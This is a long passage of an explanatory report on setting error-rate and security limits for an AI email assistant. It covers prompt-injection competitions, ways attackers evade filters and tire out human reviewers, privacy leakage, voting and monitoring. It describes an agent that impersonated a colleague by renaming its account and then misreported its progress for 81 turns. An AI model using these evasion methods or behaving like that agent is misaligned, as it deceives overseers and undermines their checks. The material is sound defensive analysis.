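The security company Gray Swan runs larger competitions. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes one that tested 50 agents built on models from ten AI developers. Participants made more than two million attempts and broke every agent. Zou reports a success rate of one policy violation in every 25 chats, although his total of 60,000 violations works out closer to one in 33.

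Every agent could have failed even if attempts rarely succeeded. Two million attempts spread over 50 agents is an average of 40,000 each. If only one attempt in 10,000 worked, an agent facing 40,000 independent attempts would still have a 98% chance of failing at least once. The success rate per attempt, one in 25 or 33, is more informative than the fact that every agent failed. It is hundreds of times higher than the assistant's limit of one in 20,000.

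Newer models do much better against attacks collected in such competitions. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which found that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a Gray Swan contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Those attacks were written for other models, whereas Argon's 34% failure rate within 320 queries came from attacks developed against Argon itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had already found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for 12 published defences.

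### Limiting the number of attempts

Since the expected number of disclosures is k × p, cutting the number of attempts tenfold helps as much as cutting the success rate tenfold. If the company could reduce injection attempts from 1,000 a year to 100, it could accept one success in 2,000 attempts. A 1% miss rate would still be 20 times too high if every missed email caused a disclosure.

A rate limit caps how many messages from one sender the assistant processes in an hour or a day. It slows down automated attacks that need hundreds of tries, but a patient attacker can spread those tries over several months. A daily limit of three messages per sender still allows about 1,100 a year.

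A lockout blocks a sender after a set number of suspicious messages. Suppose the company blocks an address as soon as the filter flags one attack. If the filter catches 99% of attacks, each address gets about one try, with a 1% chance of success. But new email addresses are nearly free, and using 100 of them brings the chance of at least one success back to 63%. Lockouts work best where an identity is expensive or hard to replace, such as a verified customer account. An attacker who can forge a customer's address might also use a lockout to cut that customer off.

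For logins, NIST's guidance on digital identity allows no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. Someone guessing a random six-digit code, which has a million possibilities, would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it in 100 different guesses. In 100 attempts against a filter that misses 1% of attacks, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Lockouts also suit passwords better because the system can detect a wrong guess. The assistant may not detect a failed injection, particularly if the email passed the filter and the assistant ignored the injected instructions, so the attempt would not count towards a lockout. A failed injection can also help the attacker improve the next one, whereas a wrong guess at a password rules out only that password.

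### Hiding feedback

Attackers improve faster when they can see why an attempt failed. Kurakin and colleagues compared attackers who could read the defending model's reasoning with attackers who couldn't. When the attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash with 150 queries, Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios with its reasoning hidden and 92% with it visible. Gemini 3.8 Flash as defender resisted in 73% with its reasoning hidden and 61% with it visible.

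The email assistant should therefore not tell senders which rule blocked a message or how suspicious it was rated. A brief, uniform reply would give away less, and customers whose harmless emails were blocked would still know to contact someone. Hiding feedback can slow the search for a working attack, but an attacker who receives the stolen data knows that the attack worked and can still reuse it.

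Kramár and colleagues warn that if a filter's decision varies from one try to the next, an attacker can resubmit the same request until it passes. A filter that always makes the same decision on the same text prevents this. The agent's response may still vary, so an attacker may benefit from resending an email that has already passed the filter.

### Practice and reuse

The company can limit attempts only on its own assistant. An attacker who knows or guesses which model the company uses may be able to rent access to that model, build a similar assistant and practise in private. The company's logs would contain only the finished attack. The assumed 1,000 attempts a year are emails that arrive, so they don't include any private practice.

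How much an attacker gains from practising on one system depends on how well the attacks transfer to another. Zou reports that between 15% and 50% of successful attacks in Gray Swan's 2025 competition also worked on other models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their challenge against models that hadn't taken part. The emails worked 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. The same emails also worked 37% of the time against a GPT-4o assistant that analysed data files.

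If an attacker practised elsewhere until an attack worked, and that attack transferred 15% of the time, the first email to reach the company would have a success rate 3,000 times the limit. The rate for newer models is less than 1%, but 1% is still 200 times the limit. That rate was also measured using attacks carried over from a competition, and someone practising on an exact copy of the assistant would probably do better.

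One successful attack can also make the next target easier to attack. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by letting Argon, the attacker, reuse in later scenarios what had worked in earlier ones. Argon started with no stored examples. With a limit of 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 35% of scenarios when Argon couldn't store its successes and in only 5% when it could.

The models also share weaknesses. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, despite attacking each model separately. Switching to another supplier's model may therefore leave many of the same tasks exposed.

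Because attackers can reuse an email that works, the total number of disclosures across companies can vary widely from year to year. If 1,000 companies used the same assistant and each was at its limit of 0.05 expected disclosures from attacks a year, they would together expect 50 a year. Most years might have far fewer, but in one year a single working email might affect hundreds of companies. A supplier that sees attacks on all its customers could block such an email after the first few cases, whereas each customer alone might see it only once.

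### The assistant's requirement

One success in 20,000 attempts is a reasonable limit for ordinary attacks, such as copied injections from many unrelated senders. For a persistent attacker, a better limit covers the whole campaign, meaning all attempts by one attacker with a single aim.

Suppose the company expects one serious campaign a year and allots its whole allowance of 0.05 to that campaign. If success would expose one customer's records, the campaign may have at most a 5% chance of succeeding, however many attempts the attacker makes. If the attacker could reuse the same email to steal ten customers' records before anyone noticed, the limit would fall to 0.5%.

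Published results give a rough idea of how demanding a 5% limit is.

| Model and type of attack | Attempts allowed | Success rate | Multiple of the 5% limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5, any goal | 64 | 30.66% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, goals that change something in the system | 64 | 7.90% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, harmless goals | 150 | 13% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, harmless goals | 320 | 34% | 6.8 |

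None of these tests used a full set of guardrails, and the attackers received more feedback than someone emailing the company would normally get, so the real success rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because an attacker may make more than 320 attempts or use a stronger model.

The company should set a limit of either one disclosure in 20,000 ordinary attempts or a 5% chance of success for a campaign with a stated number of attempts, type of feedback and strength of attacker. Each limit uses the full allowance of 0.05, so if the company expects both ordinary attempts and a campaign, it has to divide the allowance between them. An even split would tighten the limits to one disclosure in 40,000 ordinary attempts and a 2.5% chance of success per campaign.

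## Setting the error rate for long sequences of actions

The other half of the company's tolerance, 0.05 serious disclosures a year, covers accidents. Whether the assistant stays within it depends on how many actions it takes and how often one goes wrong.

### The compounding formula

The formula for repeated attacks also works for accidents. If each action goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that n actions all go right is:

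(1 − e)^n

At an error rate of 0.1% per action, an agent completes 10 actions without error 99% of the time, but 1,000 actions only 37% of the time.

Most of the assistant's 3,000,000 actions a year are searches, lookups and drafts inside the company. Only the 60,000 that send something out can disclose a record to an outsider, so the company divides its allowance of 0.05 accidental disclosures a year by 60,000. The result is 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, or one accidental disclosure in 1.2 million outgoing actions. An error rate of 0.1% on outgoing actions would cause 60 disclosures a year, which is 1,200 times the allowance.

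| Disclosures per outgoing action | Chance of none in 1,000 actions | Chance of none in a year | Expected number a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 37% | almost zero | 60 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 0.000083% | 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

Only the two middle columns assume that errors are independent, since the expected number of errors in the last column is n × e either way, as with attacks. The limit of one in 1.2 million therefore holds even where the compounding formula fails. Where the errors occur still determines which remedies will work.

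### Constant error rates and half-lives

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a person needs for it. Ord found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of that time fitted the data well. Under this model every agent has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. A likely explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

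The model also predicts that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 99% of the time on tasks a seventieth as long, and 99.9% of the time on tasks about a seven-hundredth as long. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a somewhat steeper drop, in which tasks had to be four to six times shorter for 80% success than for 50%. The paper had too little data to measure success rates as high as 95% with confidence.

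Ord later changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably have no constant half-life and that their error rate falls during a task. This would make high reliability harder to reach, because for a given half-life, an agent would make more of its mistakes early. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that one analysis fitted the data with a shape parameter of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, where 1 means a constant rate. With those values, an agent would reach 99% success only on tasks no longer than 1/1,160 to 1/110 of its half-life.

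Zhao argues that the data can't show a falling error rate, because they come from different tasks of different lengths rather than from following one task over time. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of ten minutes on the hard half of its tasks and ten hours on the easy half. It would fail nearly all the hard tasks and complete most of the easy ones, whether they took one hour or two. Overall, it would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks, which would make it look as though it almost stopped making mistakes after the first hour. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

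### Errors that cluster in particular tasks

Running the same task several times helps separate bad luck from hard tasks. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs. If every task had the same success rate p and runs were independent, pass^k would equal p^k.

Measured results are far from that. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail customer-service tasks on a single run, but only 25% on all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed about 2% on all eight. The model was evidently dependable on some tasks and much less so on others.

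*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, email and databases. All three runs failed in 65% of model-task pairs and succeeded in 12.5%. Only about 24% of runs succeeded overall, so if errors had been spread evenly across the pairs, all three runs would have succeeded in just 1.3% of them.

Zhao re-examined whether the error rate changes during a task by using repeated runs to compare how fast single-run success and pass^2 fall as tasks get longer. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling error rate for any model. In an older release of METR's data, there was evidence of a rising rate for five leading models. In the newer release, similar evidence for nine of ten leading models disappeared when Zhao separated tasks with measured human times from those with estimated times. These findings all depend on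 assumptions that the data can't verify. Even a rising rate might only mean that longer tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture.

The kind of work may matter more than its length. Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Answering customers' questions from their records is probably closer to document processing.

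Errors can be easier to prevent when they cluster in one type of message. Suppose the assistant sends 60,000 messages a year, and 600 of them concern customers who share a name with someone else. If it sends one in ten of those 600 to the wrong person and makes no other errors, it causes 60 disclosures, an average error rate of 0.1%. Requiring an account number before the assistant opens a record with a shared name could prevent most of these disclosures, and the other 59,400 messages would need no extra check.

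### Early mistakes and missed repairs

The compounding formula also assumes that errors are independent, but an early mistake can determine everything that follows. If the assistant opens the account of the wrong Ms Okafor, it may read and summarise the payment history correctly, then send it to the person who asked, who isn't entitled to it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that began in a similar way. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

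Wang and colleagues traced where the error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged something wrong in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often agents repair their mistakes and succeed.

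Lee's results are compatible with this, even though successful and failed runs looked alike until halfway and differed clearly only after three quarters of the run. Lee compared which tools the agents used, and an agent that has opened the wrong account may go on using all the usual tools. Lee also found that one call to an unusual tool made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual, which again contradicts independence.

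If an agent makes mistakes at rate e and catches a share c of them in time, its effective error rate is e × (1 − c). An agent that picks the wrong customer in 1% of cases but catches 90% of those mistakes in time has an effective error rate of 0.1%. To catch a disclosure in time, the agent must notice the mistake before the message is sent.

### Why task failure is a poor guide to disclosure

Studies of task failure score the final state, so an agent that makes a mistake and corrects it counts as successful. If the assistant emails a payment history to the wrong Ms Okafor, notices and then emails the right one, a benchmark might record a success. But most failed tasks leak nothing. A task failure rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the disclosure rate.

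The required rates are also far outside the range anyone has measured. The assistant's allowance is about one accidental disclosure in 2.4 million tasks. If Ord's original model applied to disclosures, an agent with a half-life of ten hours would meet that allowance only on tasks that take a person about a fiftieth of a second. This calculation shows how little we can infer about such rare events from a half-life measured around 50% success. It is not an estimate of how often the assistant would leak.

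Two findings probably do carry over. Disclosures are likely to cluster in certain kinds of task, because the same ambiguous records will mislead the agent every time, and an early mistake about who someone is can cause errors in many later actions. Tests on sensitive data are needed to measure how often either problem leads to a disclosure.

### How disclosures accumulate

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *CIMemories*. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 personal facts each about matters such as health, money and relationships. A model received all the facts about one person and had to write messages on that person's behalf to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or a financial adviser. A fact such as high blood pressure could be necessary in a message to the doctor but inappropriate in one to the financial adviser.

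The main measure was the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it should have withheld them. For GPT-5 this rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. If every task had carried the same 0.1% risk, the compounding formula would give only 3.9%, so some later tasks must have caused far more leaks than the first. When the model wrote each message five times, the share reached 25.1%. If each fact had been equally likely to leak in each run, the share would have reached 40%, which means that many facts leaked repeatedly.

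These percentages are shares of a person's facts, so they can't be compared directly with a rate per outgoing action. But for somebody with 147 facts, 9.6% means that up to 14 are revealed to the wrong recipient in 40 messages. That is up to about one fact for every three messages, while the allowance is one serious disclosure in 1.2 million. But revealing many of these facts would not count as a serious disclosure, and the assistant need not load a customer's whole file before writing a reply.

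Withholding more information also meant leaving out facts the messages needed. GPT-4o had the lowest leakage of the eight models tested, at 14.8%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. Qwen-3 32B included 58% and leaked 69%. Instructions to protect privacy mostly led models to share everything or nothing instead of choosing which facts to include.

GPT-5 supplied the benchmark's labels for what counted as inappropriate. This may have favoured GPT-5 when Mireshghallah and colleagues tested it, although they kept only the clearest cases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) did not use the benchmark for its main experiments because many of the facts make sense only together and much of the released data has blank labels.

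Later work shows that training can change the leakage rate considerably. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same benchmark with five runs per task. After 48 tasks, the original model had leaked about 26% of facts, and a version trained to judge what information suits each recipient had leaked less than 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that training a model to be more helpful could make it worse at separating necessary facts from inappropriate ones. An error rate measured on one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

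### Harmless pieces that combine

So far each disclosure has been harmful by itself, but an assistant can also reveal a secret over several messages. Suppose it tells a supplier in March that reference 4417 has an appointment on the 12th, in April that 4417 is Ms Okafor's reference, and in May that appointments on the 12th are for customers who have fallen behind on their payments. Each message might pass a check for sensitive data, but the supplier now knows that Ms Okafor has fallen behind on her payments.

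Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested whether agents combine such pieces themselves. They invented 288 histories in which several conversations together revealed something sensitive about a person, such as a repayment plan for overdue rent, but no single conversation did. The agent then had to do an ordinary job that didn't require the secret, and was told not to volunteer private facts.

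With six memory systems, the agent stated the complete secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, counting a case only if at least two of three answers did so. When the agent could read every past conversation in full, the figure was 22.9%. The model was small and completed the job in at most a fifth of cases with any of the memory systems, so a stronger model might behave differently. In a separate test, removing the clues that linked the pieces could change whether the agent revealed the secret, even though it could still see every sensitive value. A filter that looks only for sensitive values would miss that difference.

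Yang and colleagues measured an agent that combines facts in one answer, but a recipient can also combine facts from separate messages. Ten messages to the same supplier form 45 pairs and 20 messages form 190, so the opportunities to combine facts grow faster than the number of messages. The compounding formula can't represent this because no single action contains the error. To catch these errors, the company would have to compare each outgoing message with what that recipient already has.

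Long-term memory makes this kind of disclosure possible and may not improve the agent's work. Khanal and colleagues tested agents with ten models and found that giving them a memory of earlier steps either lowered each model's scores on long tasks or made no difference.

### Taking fewer actions

Sending fewer messages reduces the expected number of disclosures. If the company dropped half of the outgoing messages, it would expect 30 disclosures at an error rate of 0.1%, provided the dropped messages were as risky as the rest. The easiest messages to drop are acknowledgements, which rarely contain records, so the reduction would probably be smaller. To meet the allowance this way alone, the company would have to limit the assistant to 50 messages a year.

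Splitting a long task into shorter ones doesn't reduce the number of errors if the agent still takes the same actions. It helps only if a person or an automated system checks the results between tasks.

### Checks before irreversible steps

A checkpoint can mean a saved state that the agent returns to after a mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also warn that with current tools, a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. The email assistant, for example, could send a misdirected file twice.

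Lee estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual tools at the three-quarter mark, success among those runs would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Restarting is harmless while the assistant is still reading and drafting, but it can't undo a sent email. The company should therefore design tasks so that sending comes last.

A check just before sending is more useful than a saved state. According to Wang and colleagues, the controls that would have reached most of the failures include an independent judge that reads the ignored evidence and a fresh look at the facts the agent relies on. They based this on past runs and didn't test the controls in operation. The assistant's check could reread the customer's record and compare the name, account number and address with those in the draft. To bring 60 disclosures a year down to 0.05, it could miss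 only one wrong message in 1,200. A check that caught 99% would leave 0.6 a year.

### Voting over repeated runs

Another proposal is to run each step several times and accept the majority's answer. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) break a task into small steps and have several models do each one. If each run is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, at least three of five runs will be wrong only 0.116% of the time. They report that using up to 13 runs for contested steps lowers the rate to 3.4 errors per million, a quality target in manufacturing.

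The calculation changes when the runs share errors. Patel and colleagues give a formula for this case, in which ρ is the correlation between errors, p is the error rate of one run and P is the error rate of the vote if errors are independent:

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

The second term doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between repeated runs, 0.18 when they vary the randomness setting, and about 0.08 when they use models from different developers. Even at 0.08, a 5% error rate leaves the vote wrong about 4,000 times per million, more than 1,000 times the reported result. The paper also states that a correlation of up to 0.99 would be tolerable, but by its own formula, the limit for 13 runs is about 0.00005.

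Adding runs only when a vote is contested has a further problem. In the procedure Patel and colleagues describe, three matching answers out of five win the vote, so three matching wrong answers would end it before any extra runs took place.

Because errors cluster in Lee's data, taking the majority result of three runs would have left overall success at about 23%. It would have corrected the 248 pairings in which only one run failed, but failed on the 267 in which only one run succeeded. Voting should do better where each run is usually right, as Patel and colleagues assume, but it can't help when a record causes every run to make the same error.

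The *CIMemories* results suggest that voting would remove part of the leakage. The GPT-5 figures are consistent with a simple pattern in which about 5% of facts leak in every run and each of the others leaks in about 5% of runs. Under that pattern, if the assistant wrote five drafts and kept only the facts that appeared in at least three, almost all of the occasional leaks would disappear and the consistent ones would remain, cutting the leakage roughly in half. The drafts would have to stay inside the company until the vote was over, because sending all five would disclose more than sending a single draft without a vote.

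For the email assistant, suppose a single run sends a record to the wrong person in 0.1% of outgoing actions, or an expected 60 disclosures a year. A majority vote of five runs would reduce that to about one every 1,700 years if the runs' errors were independent, but would still leave 4.8 a year if their errors had a correlation of 0.08. A final check that missed 1% of those 4.8 would bring the total to just under 0.05 a year, but only if the check didn't tend to miss the same mistakes as the vote.

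## Limiting false alarms and the load on human reviewers

A check that blocks every outgoing message has a miss rate of zero and is useless. When the company sets a miss rate for the email assistant, it also has to limit false alarms. People who get too many false alarms tend to switch the filter off or stop reading its warnings.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more harmful items but also stops more harmless ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this trade-off in a classifier that predicts what an agent's tools can do, such as send or delete. The classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When it also referred uncertain cases to a person, misses fell to 11%, but needless interruptions rose to 7%.

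On the pessimistic assumption that each of the 1,000 injection attempts a year leads to one harmful outgoing action, the other 59,000 outgoing actions are harmless. At Yan's rates, the change would catch 30 more harmful actions and cause 1,770 more false alarms, or 59 for each extra catch.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, counted letting through the most dangerous actions as 50 times worse than a false alarm. Under that weighting, the policy that scored best on 125 mostly difficult test actions was to refer almost everything to a person. Kramár and colleagues weighted error rates rather than individual mistakes, and gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. With 59 harmless messages for every harmful one, their weighting would still treat each missed attack as about six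 times worse than each false alarm.

Another method is to cap false alarms first and then catch as much as possible within that cap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on filters that stop people from extracting dangerous information, set its thresholds this way. The email assistant's cap can come from its 99.9% availability target, which allows 120 unfinished tasks a year. If every false alarm left a task unfinished, the filter could wrongly stop at most 120 of the 59,000 harmless messages, or 0.2%.

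Too many false alarms also weaken security. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reacted to frequent approval requests. Some gave the agent full access, and others wrote rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission prompts switched off. If a filter missed 1% of attacks and employees switched it off for a quarter of the assistant's work, the overall miss rate would be about 26%, assuming attacks were spread evenly across that work.

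### Why most alarms are false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick.

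The share of alarms that are real is:

(harmful actions × catch rate) ÷ (harmful actions × catch rate + harmless actions × false-alarm rate)

The table applies this to a filter that catches 99% of the assistant's harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones.

| Actions checked in a year | Harmful actions | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
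| All 3,000,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 29,990 | 3% |
| 60,000 outgoing | 1,000 | 990 | 590 | 63% |
| 60,000 outgoing | 100 | 99 | 599 | 14% |
| 60,000 outgoing | 1 | 1 | 600 | 0.2% |

If the filter checks every action, employees face about 31,000 alarms a year, or 85 a day. A perfect catch rate would add only 10 real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3,000.

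Checking only outgoing actions cuts false alarms to about 600 without any improvement in the filter. The company would then need another control for disclosures inside its own systems, such as an employee seeing a record without permission. The last two rows are probably more realistic, because the agent will ignore many injections. As the agent resists more of them, reviewers will find fewer real alarms among the false ones.

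Developers of coding agents also limit what their filters check. Anthropic lets its agent read files and edit those inside the current project without consulting the judge. In an example Trębacz and colleagues give from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no approval, and the other 720 went to an automated reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation cautions that the reviewer sees only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross the sandbox's boundary, so it can miss harmful actions if that boundary is badly drawn.

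### Adding filters

False alarms accumulate when any one of several filters can stop an action. If five filters each stop 2% of harmless actions independently, together they stop:

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

For the assistant, that is about 5,700 harmless messages a year, or 16 a day. This is 47 times the annual cap of 120. To stay under the cap, each filter could wrongly stop only about 0.04% of harmless messages. The total would be lower if the filters tended to stop the same harmless messages.

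False alarms also accumulate over a task. Anthropic's judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls. If a filter with that rate checked all 25 actions in each of the assistant's tasks, it would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless tasks.

A cascade of filters, like Anthropic's two-stage judge, reduces this problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade tested on a month of real traffic to one of Anthropic's models. A lightweight probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system flagged only 0.05% of queries. But the second filter can also overrule a correct alarm. In Anthropic's test on synthetic attempts to send data out, adding the judge's second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

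### Published error rates

Developers have published both error rates for some filters, usually from different test sets. The table also includes an independent test of Anthropic's judge, as summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Filter | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge for Claude Code (Anthropic) | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped instructions; 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
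| The same judge and its fixed rules, tested independently (BestHub) | 19.8% of 111 harmless actions | 81.0% of 142 harmful actions |
| Automated reviewer for Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic actions that overstepped instructions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, filtering requests for cyberattacks (Kramár and colleagues) | 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts; 14.09% of harmless security questions | 8.58% of plain attack requests; 20.65% of attack requests rewritten to avoid detection |
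| Cascade against requests for weapons information (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% of real queries flagged | No miss rate; one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts |

The Gemini filter's false-alarm rate was 47 times higher on harmless security questions than on ordinary coding prompts. Customers who write to the assistant about stolen passwords or suspicious payments may likewise trigger many more false alarms than those who ask about delivery dates.

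The independent test covered 128 scenarios in which an agent was asked to do jobs such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The testers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do, so the scenarios don't represent typical use. Another language model labelled the actions, with some human checking. Fixed rules allowed some of the harmful actions, so the judge never saw them. Of the 160 actions the judge did see, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

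OpenAI calculated its 0.9% figure by treating users' own approvals as correct. If a user carelessly approved a harmful action and the automated reviewer refused it, the refusal counted as a false alarm.

When a reviewer asked for the false-positive rate of the filter in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), the authors answered that "it does not exist as one number". A buyer should therefore ask for the false-positive rates on messages like its own, including harmless messages that resemble attacks.

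### How often people catch harmful actions

A person who approves or rejects an agent's actions is also a filter with two error rates, and the measured miss rates are high.

| Study and type of approval | Harmful or unrequested actions approved | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best prompt | 24.2% | 14.2% |
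| Yan, approval of every action | 40.4% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic, planted dangerous commands | 86.4% | Not reported |

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge requests from agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. The ordinary prompt gave only a short description of the next action. The most effective prompt showed the user's original instruction, the exact file and recipient, and where the file's contents had come from, but it roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds. A plain log with the same facts was almost as effective. Volunteers who saw the log approved 32.5% of unsafe requests, and the difference between the two formats could be due to chance. Half of all requests were malicious, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than the assistant's reviewers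 would.

Yan's 113 participants had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a scripted, simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Among participants who had to approve every action, 35% let the assistant read private messages. Some may have been willing to allow this, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake.

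Another group in Yan's study set standing rules for actions such as spending money or reading private data, choosing whether the assistant could take them always, never or only with permission. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity. Participants required permission in 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

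### Approval fatigue

Reviewers become less careful as they handle more requests. In an Anthropic study, each paid tester saw one planted dangerous command among their normal permission prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting the automated alternative.

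Real users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, users let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts didn't explain what the command would do.

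Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe because reviewers get tired. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests and then becomes steadily less reliable. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it sent 72% of actions. This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, so it shows that the effect is possible, but not how common it is. An attacker could exploit the same effect by surrounding one harmful request with many harmless ones.

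If somebody had to approve all 60,000 of the assistant's outgoing actions, they would see about 164 requests a day, which would take 90 minutes at 33 seconds each. The company can spare the time, but the reviewer would review more than 50 requests in the first half hour.

### What to send to a person

The company should reserve human review for irreversible actions that a reviewer has enough information to judge. Sending a payment history to an address that isn't in the customer's record meets both conditions. The review request should show the original task, the recipient and the source of each attachment, as in the best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user could reverse the action.

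*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes alternatives to simply approving or rejecting an action, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts and letting the reviewer change a proposed action. For example, a reviewer could remove an attachment from the assistant's message and send the rest.

None of these studies establishes a safe number of requests a day. If the company set a limit of ten for each reviewer, one reviewer could handle the 99% filter on outgoing actions, which would produce about four alarms a day, including false ones. Five filters that each wrongly stopped 2% of harmless messages would exceed the limit with false alarms alone. If an attacker caused a flood of alarms, the company should hold the extra messages, because sending them automatically would reward the attacker.

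*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, which could be a sign of fatigue. It also suggests rotating reviewers and not letting people review work they benefit from. An employee waiting for the assistant to finish a task is therefore a poor choice to approve its messages.

An alarm prevents a disclosure only if the reviewer then refuses the action. If a filter stopped 99% of harmful messages but reviewers approved 24.2% of those it stopped, the combined miss rate would rise from 1% to about 25%. Reviewers should not be able to approve the worst disclosures, such as sending identity documents to an address outside the approved list.

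### When nobody answers

If no reviewer responds in time, the assistant should leave the message as a draft. If it sent the message automatically, an attacker could bypass review just by waiting until the office closed.

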